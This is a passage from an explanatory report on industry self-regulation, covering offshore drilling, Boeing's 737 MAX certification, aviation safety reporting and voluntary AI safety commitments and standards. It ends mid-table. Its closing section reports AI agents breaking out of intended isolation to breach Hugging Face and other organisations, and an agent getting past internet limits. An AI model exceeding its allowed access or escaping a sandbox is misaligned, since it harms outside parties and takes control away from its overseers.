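In 1990 a National Research Council committee warned MMS that inspecting equipment against a checklist encouraged companies to think that compliance was all safety required. MMS considered requiring each company to run a safety-management programme. In 1993 API instead published a voluntary management standard, Recommended Practice 75, which covered hazard analysis, training and changes to equipment. MMS encouraged but did not require companies to use it. In 2009 MMS proposed making four parts of such a programme compulsory. API and several companies, including BP, objected, and MMS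 had not finished the rule when BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico.

### The test nobody had defined

Snow reports in *Spill panel* that the blowout on 20 April 2010 killed 11 workers and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

Earlier that evening, the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched for pressure to rise or fluid to flow. The pressure in the drill pipe rose repeatedly, at one point to 1,400 psi, which meant that the seal had failed. But a second pipe showed no flow, and the crew explained away the first reading and accepted the second.

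President Obama's National Commission on the disaster found that neither federal rules nor industry standards specified how to run this test or interpret the result. The sensor had worked, but nobody had set a reading at which the crew should stop the job. BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, had sent executives to the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that cost working time.

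The Commission also found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. Yet the United States reported fewer injuries than its peers, which suggests that companies there failed to report many injuries.

The Commission criticised API's standards for reflecting what almost every company could already achieve rather than the industry's best practice. The government's reliance on those standards had weakened its own rules. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* lists the main recommendations, including a new independent safety agency, a requirement to assess risks, and an industry safety institute like the nuclear operators' INPO. The institute was to be separate from API. In a passage of its report quoted by ThinkProgress, an advocacy outlet, the Commission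 called API "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution" because it worked by consensus and had a record of opposing stricter rules.

Scientific American's *Safety First* points out two obstacles to copying INPO. Offshore rigs vary more than reactors do, and the oil companies might need an exemption from antitrust law before they could inspect one another.

API rejected the criticism. Van Ryan (2011), in *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, quotes API's director for exploration and production as saying that the Commission had cast doubt on a whole industry after reviewing a single incident. One accident is a small sample, but the comparison of death rates covered six years, and the lack of guidance on pressure tests affected other companies' wells too.

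### What changed offshore

The government broke up MMS and moved safety enforcement into a separate bureau that collects no revenue. In October 2010 it also made another API document, Recommended Practice 75, compulsory as the main new safety rule. Companies had until November 2011 to comply. A 2013 revision gave every worker the authority to stop dangerous work and required audits by accredited outside firms, though the companies still hire and pay their auditors.

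In 2011, API set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside its own organisation, against the Commission's advice. The centre accredits auditors, collects members' reports of incidents and publishes combined figures. This spreads lessons between companies, but membership is voluntary, and the centre doesn't send its own teams to rate members' rigs, as INPO does with reactors.

Serious accidents continued. In November 2012, a year after the compliance deadline, three workers died on a platform owned by Black Elk Energy when welding ignited vapours from an oil tank. A gas well blew out and burned the following July, but its crew escaped. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that safety in the Gulf had improved unevenly since 2010.

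The United States has not had another blowout on the scale of Macondo, but such disasters are so rare that sixteen years without one is only weak evidence that the reforms worked. Yearly deaths are also hard to interpret, because the numbers are small and companies drilled much less after oil prices collapsed in 2014.

### Britain's safety cases

Britain had changed its system two decades earlier, after a disaster on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers there removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump after another failed. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

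A public inquiry under Lord Cullen reported in 1990, and the government accepted all 106 of its recommendations. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator. From 1992, new regulations required every operator to write a safety case. In it, the operator identifies what could cause a major accident on a particular installation, explains what prevents one, and argues that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An installation can't operate until the regulator accepts its safety case.

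Under the American system, an inspector had to find a breach of a rule. In Britain the operator must first persuade the regulator that its operation is safe, which is more demanding where no rule exists, as with the pressure test at Macondo. The Commission's comparison of death rates favours the European approach, but it can't isolate the effect of safety cases because the European figures cover countries besides Britain and American companies ran many small, old platforms.

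A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review found that the manufacturer's safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

### How a company approves its own aircraft

Delegated approval goes further than letting an industry write the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for aircraft but lets a manufacturer's employees decide whether many parts of a design meet them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, describes how this worked at Boeing.

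1. Boeing applies for approval of a new or modified aircraft and proposes plans for showing that it meets each requirement.
2. The FAA decides which plans to handle itself and which to delegate.
3. Boeing's engineers carry out the tests and analyses.
4. For delegated work, other Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, judge the results on the FAA's behalf.
5. The FAA reviews some of this work, concentrating in theory on the riskiest parts, and certifies the design.

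Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can also let the manufacturer issue.

The United States has delegated aircraft approvals in some form for more than 50 years, and other countries do it too. The FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the blog View from the Wing. While this system was in place, only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline between 2010 and 2018.

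The FAA meant to delegate routine, well-understood work and keep new and safety-critical work for itself. On the 737 MAX, it at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, 87 percent.

### The warnings about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by tilting the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air.

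| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and finds the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, as far as investigators could find, though four authorized representatives knew |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS externally as an addition to an older system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | It hears about MCAS largely in those terms |
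| March 2016 | Managers let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 | Hours later, an official unaware of the change agrees to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| June 2016 | Engineers discuss repeated activation and faulty sensor readings | An authorized representative's concerns about both stay inside Boeing |

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In one test the response took longer, but neither Boeing nor the representatives who knew of the result had a legal duty to report it.

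Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider use of MCAS many times and that FAA staff saw it in flight tests. This may well be true. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA knew about MCAS, but that the details had gone to separate groups in fragments and Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents. The panel thought a full description would probably have led the FAA to examine the system more closely. The FAA was, in the terms of Leveson's accident analysis, acting on an outdated model of the aircraft.

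The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of the first in late 2016. In January 2017 it rejected the second because the analysis needed corrections, and in the same decision gave Boeing the authority to approve the corrected version.

Boeing employees acting for the FAA also had reason to avoid delays. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of those who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA staff unions warned in February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own designs correctly. They added that later audits would probably miss unsafe features. Government auditors had found in 2015 that the FAA's checks on delegated work often picked up paperwork errors instead of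 safety problems.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA had already sent pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. On 10 March 2019, another false reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and others had done so.

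The transport department's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, so an audit of compliance alone would have found little wrong. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) records that Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal case. Most of the money was compensation for its airline customers.

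Boeing had already built a military tanker with a safer version of MCAS. That version used at least two sensors and activated only once at a time, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls.

### Reform and a missing set of bolts

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA can't delegate the approval of a novel safety-critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. It also approves the employees who do delegated work, and it can fine managers who interfere with them. These provisions address the main failures in the MAX's certification. But a panel that the law set up reported in February 2024 that Boeing's managers could still affect those employees' pay and layoff ranking.

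On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's workers had removed the panel to repair rivets and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. They made no record of removing it, so no inspector knew to check for the bolts before the cabin wall covered the panel.

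The FAA (2026) says it withdrew Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. Both dates are before this accident, although some news reports, including Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), suggest that Boeing lost the power because of it. FAA inspectors were therefore certifying every new MAX when this one left the factory, and they also failed to notice the missing bolts. Public inspectors at the end of the production line can't easily make up for a missing record of earlier work.

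The FAA responded to the accident by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, which gave Boeing a strong reason to fix its factory. The agency also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (Fortune, 2025). The limit almost certainly mattered more, since $3.1 million is a small fraction of the price of one aircraft. The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025.

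From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some new aircraft in alternating weeks. After eight months the FAA reported that production quality was comparable in both sets of weeks, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing all certificates for the MAX and the 787. This was a much better test than the FAA had used before. View from the Wing reports that when officials tried to return some powers to Boeing in 2023, the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787.

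The results from the alternating weeks suggest that Boeing's staff did about as well as the FAA's. Some doubt remains because both could miss the same hidden defect, and Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results. The FAA continues to inspect the production line, where the bolts went missing.

### Reporting mistakes without punishment

The same agency has been much more successful at getting the aviation industry to share information about safety problems. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

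The FAA and NASA responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA descriptions of mistakes or hazards. NASA's analysts remove anything that identifies the person, then share the lesson. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty. This doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA can't punish pilots and doesn't sell aircraft, so people have little reason to distrust it. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

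Airlines later added their own reporting programmes and began analysing flight recorder data for signs of trouble. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA, uses this kind of information. It grew out of a White House commission set up after two fatal airline crashes in 1996. According to *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007), the team's goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years came from that commission.

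CAST's members study accidents, work out which measures would prevent the most deaths for the money, and agree to adopt them. Airlines adopt the measures voluntarily, but the FAA can turn a measure into law. Major airlines had already begun installing improved systems to warn pilots of nearby terrain when the FAA made them compulsory in 2000. CAST reaches decisions by consensus, as API does, but the FAA takes part in CAST's discussions and keeps the power to set stricter rules.

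### How much of the improvement was CAST's?

The risk of dying on a US airline fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, on the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary, attributes the drop to measures by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* credits those measures along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

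The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) counts risk in planeloads, so a crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and one that kills a fifth of them counts as 0.2. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) records 65 accidents totaling 13.9 planeloads, or about 0.6 a year. One more crash with no survivors would have added more than a year and a half's worth of risk, so the size of the fall in risk depends heavily on which years one compares.

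Flying was also becoming safer long before CAST existed, as worldwide figures from AeroSafety World show.

| Period | Passenger's risk of death per flight, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |

The risk roughly halved every ten years. At that rate, half of the American risk in 1998 would have remained in 2008, but only 17 percent did. CAST probably helped, and its contribution may have been sizeable, but its share of the 83 percent drop is unknown because the two measures differ and there is no comparison group of similar airlines that stayed outside CAST.

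Collecting reports also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that existing data showed more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there, including 85 when they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA could have moved the helicopter route at any time.

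### Why sharing data worked better than sharing approval

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA gains protection, while an authorized representative who finds a problem may delay an aircraft that the employer is in a hurry to sell. Both systems rely on the expertise of people inside the industry, but the first encourages them to disclose problems and the second discourages it.

Confidential reporting and delegation also fail differently. Reporting adds to the FAA's information, so if nobody reports a hazard, the agency loses a warning but keeps its inspectors, its rules and its power to ground aircraft. When it delegates an approval, the company's judgement replaces its own, which can remove a source of information and let a mistake go straight into service.

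Checks by company employees and by the regulator can be combined. In December 2015 an authorized representative at Boeing emailed colleagues to ask whether a single faulty sensor could cause MCAS to activate wrongly. If the question had also gone to FAA engineers, the agency would have had ample time to demand a second sensor before the first crash, nearly three years later.

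## AI companies' promises and the first AI standards, 2023 to early 2026

Boeing's engineers had to show that their designs met rules the FAA had written. In 2023 no American agency had comparable rules for general-purpose AI models, or the power to keep a dangerous one off the market. AI developers started with public promises instead, and they decided what most of those promises required.

### Eight promises to the White House

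In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts probe their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to reward people who reported flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-made pictures and sound, public reports on models' abilities and limits, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

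The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so, read literally, it did not cover a new model weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version included a way to check compliance or a penalty for breaking a promise.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company carries out external red-teaming. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

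| Company | Share of the 30 points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven scores of zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but it can't exceed 20.8 percent because the other five companies each earned at most two of the three points.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average for labelling AI-made content was 92 percent, but half the companies made no image or audio models and so had nothing to label.

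These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports, and companies have good reason not to describe in detail how they guard their model weights. A company could therefore score zero on a commitment it had kept. The scoring was generous elsewhere. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

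The scoring also required considerable judgement. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if they had guessed in the same proportions. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. For example, all 16 published reports of their models' capabilities, but they might have done so anyway because the reports are also advertising.

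### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, in the same month as the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as how to write a safety framework, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. When it began, it had no way to inspect its members, as INPO does, or to fine them, as FINRA does.

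The Forum's six members took the top six places in the White House study, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. This is weak evidence that membership made them behave better, because the founders were among the richest developers and already employed safety researchers, so they would probably have scored well anyway. The scoring method also explains part of the gap. One of the 30 points, worth 3.3 percentage points, was for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and Wang and colleagues awarded it largely for membership of the Forum.

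### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral of France and Zhipu of China among them, so the group extended beyond the American firms that had gone to the White House. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

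Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to state the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable, and how it would stay below them. If the company couldn't stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. Because each company chose its own thresholds, it could keep its promise by setting them so high, or describing them so loosely, that no model ever reached one.

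By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers both the largest companies and smaller developers such as Magic, Naver and G42. METR notes that listing a document doesn't mean endorsing it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was late, publishing a draft in February 2025 and a final version that August. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

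A 60 percent success rate is a mixed result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but harder to tell whether the framework changes what the company does.

### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how the policy worked at that time.

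One threshold in the policy was the ability to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To test how close the model was to this threshold, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, compared with 63 percent for those who could also use the model with its safeguards removed.

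Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and its policy required the same response as if the model had crossed it. The company therefore had to apply its third level of safeguards. These included tighter security around the model's weights and software that screens conversations for help with such weapons.

Staff then set out the evidence in one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy, decided whether to go ahead, and nobody outside Anthropic could overrule their decision. Before release, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors but have no financial stake in it.

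In this case the policy worked as intended, because an uncertain result led to stronger safeguards. But Anthropic chose the test, judged the result and approved its own safeguards. Boeing's authorized representatives had similar powers on the 737 MAX, but the FAA had delegated those powers and could take them back.

Other frameworks give safety staff less authority or leave their authority unclear. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that override. The institute couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against the executives' wishes. At xAI, it found no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses a danger threshold.

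### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy covered training as well as release. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy said that the safety levels "implicitly" required the company "to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes this in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as a commitment to stop development and deployment until adequate safeguards were ready.

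On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with a version that drops that pledge, so it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive explained the change by saying it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

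This argument has some merit. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff. It bears all of the losses, while most of the benefit goes to other people, as with the ten firms deciding whether to follow a safety code. The pause may also do little for safety if several competitors are close behind, because they may reach the same capability a few months later with weaker safeguards.

But a pledge that applies only to a company with a clear lead can bind at most one company at a time. It binds nobody in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to skimp on safety. The original pledge was valuable partly because it didn't depend on what competitors did. If Anthropic had kept it, regulators and rival companies could have seen whether a leading developer would accept a large loss for safety. Anthropic had never announced a pause under the pledge, so nobody knows whether it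 would have paused.

The new version offers more information in exchange. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires published risk reports and a roadmap for safety work, and sets rules for choosing external reviewers and giving them access. It also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. External review could be an improvement, though the experiment in Gujarat suggests much will depend on who picks and pays the reviewers. However, the policy now specifies less about what must happen when the measurements are bad, so better measurement doesn't replace the pledge.

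OpenAI had already added a clause in April 2025 that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, which its reviewers called a "moving goalpost". In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting alternative.

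Anthropic has also kept changing the policy, issuing three further versions by 26 May, thirteen weeks after the first rewrite. By comparison, FINRA needed the SEC's approval to change one rule on day trading, and the change took 106 days. Quick revision is useful when the technology moves this fast, but it means that customers and officials rely on a framework that the company can amend next month.

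Legislators have begun to limit this freedom. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each company still decides how much to promise, and it can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

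### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies regularly. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June. The institute averaged their grades. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, where 4.0 is an A. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute gave the four highest-ranked companies these grades:

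| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |

"Existential safety" mostly concerns whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. The three leading companies did best on sharing information and worst on existential safety. That may be partly because a company can publish a document in a week, while nobody has yet shown how to control such a system.

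The institute behind the grades campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and some of the reviewers are campaigners too. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means the panel agreed or was split between Bs and Ds. eWeek points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

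Still, the index and the White House study both ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the top three, despite using different methods. Both also found large differences between companies that had made nearly the same promises. Shared promises can hide such differences, as King and Lenox warned about industry codes, and outside comparisons reveal them. Both exercises are limited because they rely on what companies publish or choose to tell them, whereas INPO's inspectors examine nuclear plants in person.

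### Two voluntary management standards

A formal technical standard should leave less room for interpretation than a promise, since its writers try to specify what counts as compliance. The main AI standards differ considerably in who writes them and what legal force they have.

| Document | Who writes it | What an outsider can check | Legal effect in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, an American government agency, after public comment | Very little, since it suggests practices without requiring them | Voluntary, though some laws refer to it |
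| ISO/IEC 42001 | International committee of experts from national standards bodies | Whether a company has a management system for AI and follows it | Voluntary, though customers may ask for a certificate |
| EN 18286 | Committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC | Whether a company's quality management covers what the EU's AI Act requires | Gives a presumption of compliance with one article of the act |
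| EU code of practice | Independent experts chosen by the European Commission, after consulting companies and others | Whether a developer has carried out specific commitments on testing, reporting and responsibility | Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the act |

In January 2023, NIST published its framework for governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks, and in 2024 it added a supplement on generative AI. NIST does not certify organisations, and they can use whichever parts they find useful. The framework gains some legal force when legislators refer to it in laws. In Texas, for example, a company accused of breaking the state's AI law can cite substantial compliance with the supplement in its defence.

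ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, contains requirements that an auditor can check. A company must assess its AI risks, assign responsibility, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds. Anthropic received a certificate in January 2025. But the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so two companies could both earn a certificate while accepting very different levels of risk. The company also hires and pays the certifier. Responsible Care's members had the same arrangement after 2005, and researchers found no significant effect on their accidents.

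Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that companies are adopting such practices more widely, but unevenly and more slowly than AI itself is spreading.

### European standards that held up a law

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, and leaves the technical detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies, write those standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that officials then check whether each standard fits the act and, if it does, cite it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding part of the law.

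The standards missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay partly to the complexity of the task, the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements in the act that no international standard covered. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the final vote, and comments from the enquiry would be held for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster procedure, which included a small group to finish the most delayed drafts, could undermine consensus.

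The first standard under the EU AI Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that a European consumer organisation helped write it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) says that a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet Article 17 of the act, which covers quality management. The act's other requirements for high-risk systems need separate standards.

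By then the EU had already postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. Rules for uses such as recruitment and credit, due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to the lateness of both the standards and the national authorities that will enforce the law, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

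Companies therefore gained sixteen months in the first group of cases, partly because a private committee missed its deadline. This is a problem even if nobody stalled deliberately, because when a law can't work without a standard, the people who write the standard also influence when the law takes effect. The act does allow the Commission to write its own specifications when the standards bodies don't deliver. The new dates don't depend on the standards, so another late draft won't automatically cause another delay.

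The committee's membership has also drawn complaints. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, examined how open the process was and how varied the experts were. In November 2026, she announced that she had asked the Commission to ensure greater openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

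### The European code for general-purpose models

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025. Rather than wait for standards from CEN and CENELEC, the Commission had a code of practice drafted in under a year. The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

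That chapter turns much of the Seoul promise into something officials can check. A signatory must write a safety framework, test its models, report to the European Commission's AI Office, and settle who is responsible for what. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says each company must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the system functions. The people who do these jobs need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Officials can check whether the jobs and budgets exist, which is more than an outsider could learn from some of the voluntary frameworks. It is much harder to check whether the person responsible for risk would prevail in a disagreement with the chief executive.

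By September 2026 the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. No Chinese company in the Future of Life Institute's index was on the list of signatories.

When the Commission confirmed the code as a way to comply with the act, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Members of Responsible Care also received fewer planned inspections, though they had done little to earn them. The AI Office has a better chance of not rewarding companies that have done little, because it can demand documents from signatories and test their models.

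Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta must still show that it complies with the act, whereas leaving a voluntary scheme would have freed it from the scheme's rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

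## AI incidents and the turn to organised self-regulation in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little supervision. The break-in happened three weeks before the European Commission gained its power to fine AI developers. Anthropic soon disclosed break-ins by its own models. By the end of September, the largest developers were planning a common standards body and had signed a safety accord with President Trump.

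### How long people took to find out

The company attacked in July was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot despite limits on its internet access. OpenAI had reported this by 25 September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after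 agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

| Case | When it happened | Who first told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days from the start of the attack |
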